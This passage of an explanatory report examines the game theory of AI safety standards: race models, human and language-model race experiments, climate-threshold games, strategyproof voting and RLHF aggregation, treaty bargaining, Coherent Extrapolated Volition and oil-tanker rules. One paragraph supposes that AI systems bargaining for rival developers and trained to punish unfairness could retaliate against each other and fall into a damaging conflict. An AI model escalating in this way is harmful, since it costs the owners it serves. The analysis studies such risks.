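A year later, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let Safe players slow down a rival that was Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. The sanctioning player also loses some speed. If the sanction is severe enough to stop both players, the Unsafe player never reaches the prize, and sanctioning can displace Unsafe play throughout the range from 33% to 78%. Strong sanctions can therefore work even when they slow the sanctioner as much as the offender. But where the risk is low, sanctions that slow the offender a lot and the sanctioner little also suppress haste that would have benefited both players.

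With rewards, a Safe player gives up some of its own speed to help another Safe player go faster, perhaps by lending staff or knowledge. This improves on ordinary Safe play only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. By the paper's formula, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3 lowers the 78% threshold to 44%. Free riding occurs here too. Safe players that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so the givers remain rare.

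In the range where the players face a dilemma, sanctions reduced Unsafe play at least as much as rewards did in most of the cases the 2020 paper simulated. But unlike sanctions, rewards didn't discourage worthwhile risks. The paper therefore favours rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is known to be high.

Real companies also differ in how many rivals they have. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, tested whether this matters by placing simulated players on networks. On a grid where every player had four neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few players had many rivals and most had only a few, Unsafe play fell at almost every combination of speed and risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator might influence a whole industry through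 a well-chosen minority of firms. Their players differ only in their connections, though, and a firm with more money or talent than its rivals is closer to the leader in the 2013 model.

### What people did

All these results concern simulated players who imitate successful players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game in pairs, each acting as a technology company. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

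Choosing Safe moved a player one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had moved the most steps by the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied.

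Only a player who won or tied the race could have a setback, and a player who had one lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

Comparing a player who always chooses Safe with one who always chooses Unsafe shows the effect of the maximum risk, r. Over nine rounds, two Safe players expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each, while two Unsafe players expect (1 − r) × 68 each. When the two types meet, the Unsafe player expects (1 − r) × 121.6 points and the Safe player expects 5.4.

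| Maximum risk | Each of two Safe players | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Each of two Unsafe players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Mutual Safe play is an equilibrium if 59 is at least (1 − r) × 121.6, which requires r to be about 0.515 or more. Mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium if (1 − r) × 68 is at least 5.4, which requires r to be about 0.921 or less. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when r is below 0.515, and mutual Safe play is the only one when r is above 0.921. Between these values, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

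The 60% and 90% versions both lie in this middle range, but choosing Safe requires much more trust in the rival at 60%. Given the payoffs in the table, a player at 60% should choose Safe only if the rival has more than a 68% chance of choosing it too. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance, predicting more Safe play at the higher risk, but found no effect. They then added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That version differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant.

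This may be partly because people can do better than always making the same choice. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and then copy the rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player wins by half a step, faces only a 10% chance of a setback, and expects about 99 points instead of 59. When players can use such strategies, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the paper's four strategies is to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

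Even so, if players reliably imitated success, that model would predict almost no Unsafe play at 90%. It comes close to the observed behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assume that people respond weakly to payoffs and often act at random.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the rival had chosen Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both had just played Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict how they raced.

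The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the effect of a rival's last move. The effect of falling behind was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, it reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Neither effect was among the preregistered predictions, and neither is proof that one move caused the next.

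The rules also allow a simpler explanation than fear for choosing Unsafe. Unsafe earns more in every round and a loser can't suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose also expects no penalty for choosing it. Outside the game, a company whose unsafe product injures people faces consequences even if it comes second.

### What language models did

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time. Google's three models chose it most often, from 73% for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite in between.

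GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted no common pattern.

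The models also differed in what influenced their choices. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. At those risk levels, these choices earn the most for a pair that always makes the same choice. Gemini-3-Flash also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, from 100% of the time to 54%, while GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level.

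Two of the language models also raced in groups of three, four and five. The 2019 model predicts that larger groups are harder to keep safe. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These figures don't confirm the prediction and are only weak evidence against it, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs and instruction length also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leader or joint leader. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

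It is uncertain whether the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. It never chose Unsafe when the game was presented as a story about technology companies, but did so up to about 33% of the time in other stories with the same rules.

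A sentence in the instructions could have an even larger effect. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

In the study, the same payoffs produced anywhere from 17% to 83% Unsafe play, depending on who was playing. Predicting how companies will behave therefore requires more than knowing the payoffs they face. The results can't forecast what AI companies will do, because the game leaves out a company's owners, staff, customers and legal duties. They also can't establish that one developer's models are safer than another's, because "Unsafe" is only a move in the game.

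### A disaster that strikes everyone

In the race experiment, a setback ruins only the player who caused it, but many safety standards exist to prevent harm to other people too. Researchers have studied such harm in a different kind of game, without a race, where everyone in a group loses if the group does too little.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, all six kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

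Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. At 10%, giving up was reasonable, because students who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share. At 90%, students in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. Half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly.

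All these students knew how much their group needed to contribute. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) withheld that information from some groups. They ran 40 groups of ten people, who could propose a common target and announce pledges before they contributed. In 20 groups, the players knew that they needed 150 units between them to avoid a loss of about €15 each. In the other 20, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 units, with every value equally likely.

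Nearly all the groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Most of the groups that didn't know it contributed less than 100 units, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less damage than uncertainty about the threshold.

Uncertainty about the threshold gives players a reason to hold back. Suppose a group of ten has exactly the 150 units it needs, and one player considers holding back a unit. A unit costs €1 and returns 5 cents to every player, so holding it back saves the player 95 cents. If the threshold is known to be 150, each player then loses €15, so nobody who trusts the others would do it. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one unit less raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That costs the player 15 cents on average, less than the 95 cents saved. But all ten players bear the extra risk and lose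 the 5 cents, so the group loses €2 for every €1 held back.

A known threshold thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game more like the stag hunt, in which people do their part as long as they expect the others to, but uncertainty about the threshold turns it back. Any standard that limits a gradual danger faces this problem, because each small relaxation looks nearly harmless to the party that makes it. The effect of a known threshold also suggests that a shared standard is easier to keep if it sets a definite line, although the line helps only if people believe that crossing it will leave them worse off. A line that negotiators pick from a range of possible thresholds doesn't change the payoffs by itself.

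The sums in these experiments were small. The winner's prize in the race was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. People may take risks with such amounts that a company wouldn't take with its survival, but the prize was also tiny compared with the profits from leading an industry. It is therefore hard to say whether larger stakes would lead to more or less risk-taking.

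The effect of private risk is clearer. Each player bore the full loss from their own setback, so they had more reason to be careful than a company does when much of the damage falls on the public. Suppose a setback took only half of the winner's earnings, and strangers bore the rest of the harm. For a player who looks only at expected earnings, a 90% maximum risk would then be equivalent to a 45% risk of losing everything. That is below the threshold of 0.515, so mutual Unsafe play would be the only equilibrium left among the two players' fixed choices.

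## Moving the standard toward one's own values

The players in the games above all knew which move was the careful one, but real groups often have to decide that first. Suppose three countries will use the same AI system and must write one specification for it. Among other things, they have to choose how cautious the system should be, from 0 (it answers every request) to 100 (it refuses anything with the slightest risk). Their ideal settings are 20, 50 and 80. None of them plans to break the specification or cheat on a test, but each would like the chosen setting to be closer to its own ideal.

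### Exaggeration and the median

If the countries report their ideals of 20, 50 and 80 honestly and adopt the average, they get 50. If the third country reports 100 instead of 80, the average rises to 56.7, which is closer to its ideal. The first country can respond by reporting 0, which returns the average to 50. But exaggerations don't always cancel out. With ideals of 20, 70 and 80, the honest average is 56.7, but if the countries report 0, 100 and 100, it rises to 66.7.

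If the countries instead adopt the median, or middle report, ideals of 20, 50 and 80 also give a standard of 50, and the third country can't improve on it by lying. Any report above 50 leaves the median unchanged, and a report of 40 would lower it to 40. The first country can't gain either, because it could only raise the median, and the second already has its ideal. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in 1980. The median is strategyproof when each participant has one ideal point on a single scale and likes a result less the further it lies from that point in either direction.

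A strategyproof rule can set a standard stricter than the middle one. If the countries always adopted the most cautious report, the standard would be 80. The third country would then have its ideal, and the others could change the result only by raising it. A group that fears accidents more than excessive caution can therefore choose a stricter standard without encouraging anyone to exaggerate, although it lets its most cautious member decide.

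A country that can't gain by lying may still gain by choosing who else takes part. If two allies with ideals of 90 join the group, the median rises from 50 to 80.

### Why no rule resists every lie

The median works here because caution lies on a single scale. A specification also has to settle questions that don't, such as whether the system should give priority to the user's wishes, the law or the public interest. Suppose the countries rank these as follows:

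| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | User | Law | Public |
| Country 2 | Law | Public | User |
| Country 3 | Public | User | Law |

Each country has one vote, and they have agreed that the user's wishes win any tie. If everyone votes honestly, the vote is a three-way tie, so country 2's last choice, the user's wishes, wins. Country 2 does better by voting for the public interest, which then wins by two votes to one.

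Choosing the median doesn't work here, because the three options can't be ordered along a line that fits these preferences. If they could, the middle option would be no country's last choice, since a country that liked one end best would prefer the middle to the other end. But every option in the table is some country's last choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule doesn't solve this problem in general. If at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless the rule always picks the same voter's favourite.

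A specification may also have to rank all its principles rather than just choose one. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters alike and put one item above another whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof when there are five or more items and an even number of voters, or four items and a number of voters divisible by four. The proof relies partly on a computer search.

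### Training a language model on several people's preferences

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers in line with their choices. The company then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that fitting one reward model to people who disagree is a way of aggregating their preferences.

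*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the standard method as an implicit Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for each comparison it wins. Suppose three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A wins six comparisons, B seven and C two, so B gets the highest score even though most people prefer A. If the first three people falsely rank B last, B's score drops to four and A wins.

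*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage such lies can do. In its model, each person weights the qualities of an answer and wants the finished system to give answers that score well on those weights. In one example, one person cares only about the first of two qualities and another only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, the system picks A, because its total value to them is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But the first person can pretend to dislike the second quality as much as the other person likes it. Their weights on that quality then cancel out, so only the first quality counts and the system picks B. This raises the liar's score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the honest person's from 0.5 to 0.

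Under one existing training method, a single liar can destroy almost all the benefit to the group in the worst case by making strong claims about a quality that nobody cares about. Preventing lies entirely can also lose most of the benefit. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result implies that a strategyproof method, one in which nobody can gain by lying, must either follow one person or always choose between the same two options. With k people, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible benefit in the worst case, or a tenth for a group of ten.

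Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that leaves people little to gain by lying. It estimates each person's weights separately, with a margin of error, and then finds every set of median weights, one for each quality, that those margins allow. It rates each possible system by the set least favourable to it and picks the system with the highest rating.

If there are d qualities and each person makes n comparisons, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves the maximum gain. The comparisons have to cover every kind of system that a lie could bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require them to cover only the best system.

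The method gives up some accuracy in return. Leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the best system, it falls short of the best possible result by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term arises because the method uses the median weights, while the group's total benefit depends on the average. This term shrinks as more people take part. The second term comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of people. To keep it constant when the group doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons, so the group makes eight times as many in total. Even when all k people have identical values, and so no reason to lie, the guarantee is k times weaker than for one person.

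The guarantee also assumes that developers can adjust each quality of the system independently, which is often untrue of safety. A system that refuses a larger share of dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones, so developers may be unable to combine the median settings for caution and helpfulness.

Other methods prevent lying but have a different drawback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies one of them, random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes. Nobody gains by lying, because a participant's report counts only if that participant is picked, and the group then does what the report says. But if three participants have ideals of 20, 50 and 80, the group ends up at an extreme, either 20 or 80, two times out of three.

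*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proposes charging each participant for the loss their feedback causes the others. Someone who exaggerates to win a decision worth 4 to them, at a loss of 6 to the others, would have to pay 6, so exaggerating isn't worthwhile. How much someone can still gain by lying depends on how accurately the system learns people's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a government that objects to a specification on principle may not accept any price.

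Lying doesn't always help an actor, though. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), two parties repeatedly select the outputs that shape a system's later training, and neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. The paper still finds that fairness, equal influence and coverage conflict.

All these results concern what a participant could gain by lying; they don't measure how often people actually lie. A paid rater may not care much about the finished system, while a government or company that has to live with a specification has a stronger motive to lie. The choice of participants may matter more than their honesty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors won't represent society's preferences.

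### Bargaining over the terms

When there are only two parties, neither report is in the middle. They could agree on a default, say 40, and adopt the median of the default and their two reports. If their ideals are 20 and 80, the result is 40, and neither can improve on it by lying. But each has a reason to push for a default closer to its own ideal.

States often have fights of this kind. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines the rules for radio, telephone networks and satellites. Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, so everyone benefits from some allocation of frequencies. Until the 1970s states settled these allocations with little conflict. Then new technologies changed their interests and bargaining power, and they began to fight over who should get which frequencies, though they all still wanted to avoid interference.

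Krasner concluded that the states' relative power decided most of these disputes. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, they established no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased. Better information or monitoring wouldn't have resolved a conflict about who should get more. But he thought institutions were still useful where states needed to coordinate, because every state would have been worse off without them.

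The same reasoning applies to informal rules. Jack Knight studied the battle of the sexes, the game in which the two firms chose a test method, and argued that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think. *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (Farrell, 2024) applies his work to relations between men and women.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objected to treating disputes over terms and the temptation to cheat as separate kinds of problem, because in almost any treaty states must first choose the terms and then keep them. In the first stage of his model, two states hold out for different deals until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and any detected breach ends cooperation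 for good.

Let r be the annual rate at which the states discount the future. A low r means that they care a lot about later years. If a state gets v a year from the deal, a from cheating undetected, and −c when cooperation has broken down, it keeps the deal as long as

r × (detection lag) ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − v)].

Patience and quick detection help meet the condition, as with the two firms. A low v makes it harder to meet, so when two states would lose equally from a breakdown, the one with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat.

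But a low r also makes each state hold out longer for better terms. Suppose a deal is worth z to state 1 and 1 − z to state 2, and the only deals on offer are z = x and the lower z = y. If the states don't settle immediately, the average delay is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, the winner gets 1 a year, the loser gets 0, and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. The table shows what happens at other rates, assuming for illustration that a cheating state gains 20 a year until its rival finds out.

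| Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which both states keep the deal | Average delay before they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 1% | 22 years | 10 years |

States that care about the future keep their agreements even when cheating is hard to detect, but they take longer to reach them. They will have to live with the terms for a long time, so they are more willing to wait for better ones. A short-lived safety standard might be easier to agree on because states would have less reason to hold out, although it brings back the last-round problem, in which states have less reason to comply when they know the agreement is about to end.

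The delays in the table are for the slowest equilibrium, and Fearon's model also has faster ones. His model allows only two deals. Standard models in which states can propose any compromise and know each other's position predict immediate agreement. Delay is more likely when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. Holding out then shows that a state can manage without a deal, and the state that would lose less from no agreement usually gets its way. Fearon notes that this supports Krasner's view.

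Research on international negotiations often finds that states argue more about terms than about cheating. For example, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. Fearon points out that such evidence can mislead, because states rarely negotiate seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to enforce. Studies of serious negotiations therefore miss many of the cases where fear of cheating was the obstacle.

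### Punishing a different idea of fairness

Two parties can agree that everyone should do a fair share without agreeing on what that is. Suppose countries A and B set up a joint inspectorate that costs 100 million a year, and A owns 80% of the plants to be inspected. A believes a fair share is half each, so it pays 50 million. B believes each should pay according to the number of its plants, so it pays 20 million and expects 80 million from A. The inspectorate is 30 million short, and each country thinks the other has underpaid by that amount.

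If both countries have promised to retaliate against cheating, both now do so. Each sees its own retaliation as enforcement and the other's as a further breach. The threat meant to keep the agreement stable ends it, even though neither country intended to cheat. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because each country already knows exactly what the other paid.

The same could happen to AI systems that bargain for their owners. Two developers might each train a system to treat others fairly and punish unfairness. Each system could work well with copies of itself and still end up in a damaging conflict with the other. Testing each system alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

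The parties can avoid some of these conflicts by defining each one's share in numbers, or by naming a judge to rule on any alleged breach before anyone retaliates. They would still have to bargain over the definition or the judge, but they would do so before either had a grievance.

### A specification that nobody needs to fight over

If the builders of a very powerful AI system can write their own values into it, everyone else has a reason to stop them or to build one first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI theory at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a specification meant to remove that reason. One of his stated aims was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the system's starting instructions.

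He suggested that the system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on the wishes they would share. In his example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. The proposal extends this idea to all of humanity, and to moral as well as factual questions. The procedure is only a starting point, because the resulting system could replace it with something people would like better.

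Yudkowsky defended the idea with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a system and fear making a mistake. They consider what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew with the same task. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that both sides could accept, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be to look beyond one's present beliefs and include everyone in the world. The programmers can accept this because they expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam, and the atheist can accept it because he expects the opposite.

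Such an agreement would reduce enmity, as defined in the 2013 race model. If every team would give its system the same instructions, no team would lose anything if a rival succeeded safely, so none would accept more risk to make its own values prevail.

The proposal may fail because people's values would still differ however long they reflected. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the proposal's main problems. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates it with a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief and a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical question. Yudkowsky answers that the system should act only where people's wishes agree and otherwise keep options open. That protects people from having another group's values imposed on them, but it doesn't settle the questions they are most likely to fight about.

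The builders would also still have a great deal of influence, because they would have to decide how to extrapolate a person's wishes and how to weigh strong wishes against common ones. Yudkowsky admitted that these choices could have a huge effect on humanity's future, but he thought they would be too technical to obviously favour any political side. That seems plausible only while nobody can predict whom a method would favour. Once the groups can predict this, they have as much reason to fight over the method as they had to fight over the values.

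Some critics worry that the majority would rule everyone else. Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own wish instead, but thought this a worse starting point because it couldn't be undone. A collective procedure could later let individuals decide for themselves, but individual wishes could never change the rules for how people affect one another. The online discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* raises a different objection, that a system shouldn't promote people's extrapolated values while their actual values differ and conflict. People may well fight a system that acts on wishes they don't yet have.

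Yudkowsky's argument works best for groups that think they might be wrong. It gives someone who simply wants to own the world no reason to hold back, and he set such people aside. He said he didn't know whether there would be anything left to fight over even among cautious, well-meaning projects. He also didn't claim to know how to build the system. Using the idea to end a race would be difficult in practice too, because rivals would have to believe that the builders had really put the neutral specification into the system.

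### An illustration of who is tempted to leave

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a standard's position affects its stability. Actor A's ideal is 0, actor B's is 1, and the standard is at x. Each actor's loss is the distance between its ideal and the standard, so A loses x and B loses 1 − x. If either leaves, the standard collapses and both lose 0.7.

| Standard x | A's loss | B's loss | Who gains by leaving |
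|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Nobody |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nobody |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Nobody |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

As x rises, A becomes more tempted to leave and B less so. The standard holds if x is between 0.3 and 0.7. If A could manage better without the standard, so that it would lose only 0.4 from a collapse, the standard would hold only if x were between 0.3 and 0.4. The actor that needs the standard less can therefore move it toward its own ideal. If each actor would lose less than 0.5 from a collapse, no standard would satisfy both.

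Suppose the standard is at 0.6 and B can have it rewritten to 0.8. Critics accuse AI companies of trying to do this with the rules for their own industry. The change cuts B's loss from 0.4 to 0.2 if A stays, but raises it to 0.7 if A leaves. When B doesn't know how much A would lose from a collapse, the change is worth the risk only if the chance of A leaving is below 40%.

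## Oil tankers and diesel cars: what an inspector can see

Each party to a standard wants to know whether the others are keeping it. How easily they can find out depends partly on what the standard regulates. Two treaty rules on oil tankers make a good comparison because both were meant to keep oil out of the sea and applied to the same industry over the same years. Shipowners complied with the more expensive rule much better than the cheaper one. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell tried to explain why in *Regime design matters* (1994), which was abridged in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007).

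### Two rules for the same oil

After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil sticks to the walls of its tanks. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater to steady the ship, wash out the others, and pump the oily water overboard before they reached the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, a teaching case, puts the loss at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. By the 1970s tankers were releasing an estimated million tons a year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents. The oil killed seabirds and washed up on beaches, but this damage cost the shipowners almost nothing. The discharges were hard to stop because countries with large fleets had little interest in doing so and those with dirty beaches had little power over the ships.

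In 1954 governments agreed that ships within fifty miles of a coast could not discharge water containing more than 100 parts of oil per million. In 1962 they extended the limit to new tankers anywhere at sea. Oil companies expected rules requiring expensive equipment to follow, so Shell promoted a cheaper method called load-on-top. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil float up, drains the water from underneath and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. This saves oil and needs no new equipment, but in normal use it broke the limit.

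The oil companies therefore asked governments to change the limit, but they didn't get a weaker one. In 1969 governments unanimously adopted three new limits. Near the coast, a discharge may leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole voyage, it may release no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. A tanker that carries 100,000 tons may therefore release 6.7 tons of oil on a voyage, compared with about 400 tons before. According to Shell, a crew that used load-on-top carefully could meet these limits. The limits took effect in 1978.

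By then the United States had concluded that nobody could enforce limits on discharges. It wanted tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which have their own pipes so that ballast water never touches oil, and it threatened to require them unilaterally if other countries refused. A conference in 1973 adopted the requirement for large new tankers by 30 votes to 7, as part of a treaty known as MARPOL. When the United States asked in 1977 for the tanks on existing ships too, oil companies proposed crude oil washing instead. In this method, crews spray the tanks with the cargo itself while unloading, so that oil that would have become waste goes to the buyer. Governments compromised in 1978 by letting owners of older tankers choose either method and requiring both on tankers built after 1982.

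According to Mitchell's teaching case, load-on-top could save about $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker, took up cargo space, raised the cost of each voyage by $1,500 and brought the owner no benefit. Cost alone would have led owners to follow the discharge limits and resist the equipment rule. One analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance with the equipment rule would be "negligible".

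### How well owners kept each rule

The analyst was wrong. Mitchell checked the equipment on the large tankers in service at the end of 1991 and found that nearly all complied.

| Year of construction | Equipment required | Large tankers that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

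The list leaves out any older tankers that owners scrapped to avoid the cost of refitting. But that omission can't explain the 98% for newer ships, and the figures were high for tankers of all nations, including nations that had voted against the rule.

No such count exists for the discharge limits. Surveys by oil companies show that between 1972 and 1977 their own tankers released about three times as much oil per voyage as the 1978 limit would allow. Independent tankers, two thirds of the fleet, released about thirty times as much. The companies stopped the surveys before the limit took effect, so the figures show how much owners had to cut their discharges but don't record any breaches. For later years, Mitchell relies on two studies by the US National Academy of Sciences, which assumed that half the world's tankers were breaking the limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. Oil slicks, dead seabirds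 and admissions by independent owners' representatives also suggest that breaches were common. The exact rate is uncertain, but it was clearly much higher than for the equipment rule.

### Who could see a breach

A tanker that made ten trips a year for thirty years had 300 opportunities to break the limit on total discharges, most of them far from land. Captains had to record discharges in a book, so they were expected to report their own offences. Crews of planes and naval ships looked for slicks, but they often couldn't tell which tanker had left one, or whether it had released more than 60 litres per mile.

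Inspectors in port could check the limit for a whole voyage more easily. Crews cleaned their tanks on the way back from a delivery, so a tanker that arrived to load its next cargo with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped the oil. But only the ports that exported oil could make this check, and most of their governments cared little about pollution at sea. A port that inspected ships also risked losing business to a neighbour that didn't. A representative of the oil companies told Mitchell that he knew of no prosecution based on this limit.

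An owner could break the equipment rule only when buying or refitting the ship, and at least three other parties had to know about it: the shipbuilder, the insurer, and a classification society, a private body that surveys ships so that insurers can set their rates. The ship's flag state, the country where it was registered, also had to have it surveyed before issuing a pollution certificate. After that, inspectors in any port could look at the certificate and the equipment. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. Several of these states had voted against segregated ballast tanks, but all fourteen checked the certificates. They already inspected ships for other reasons, so the extra check added little work.

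Visible compliance also helped reassure competitors. An owner who wanted to obey the discharge limits had to assume that many rivals would keep dumping oil and undercut him. Under the equipment rule, he could see that his rivals had also paid for the tanks. His position was then more like a stag hunt, in which a firm willing to take a precaution mainly needs to know that others will take it too.

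### Who could refuse a ship

When a coastal state found that a ship had broken the limits on the high seas, it had to send the evidence to the flag state. Flag states earned fees from shipowners and had reason to fear that a strict policy would drive the owners to register elsewhere. Between 1983 and 1990, fewer than 15% of the cases referred to flag states ended in a fine. Port and coastal states fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected, and they dropped 36% of the cases from their own waters for lack of evidence.

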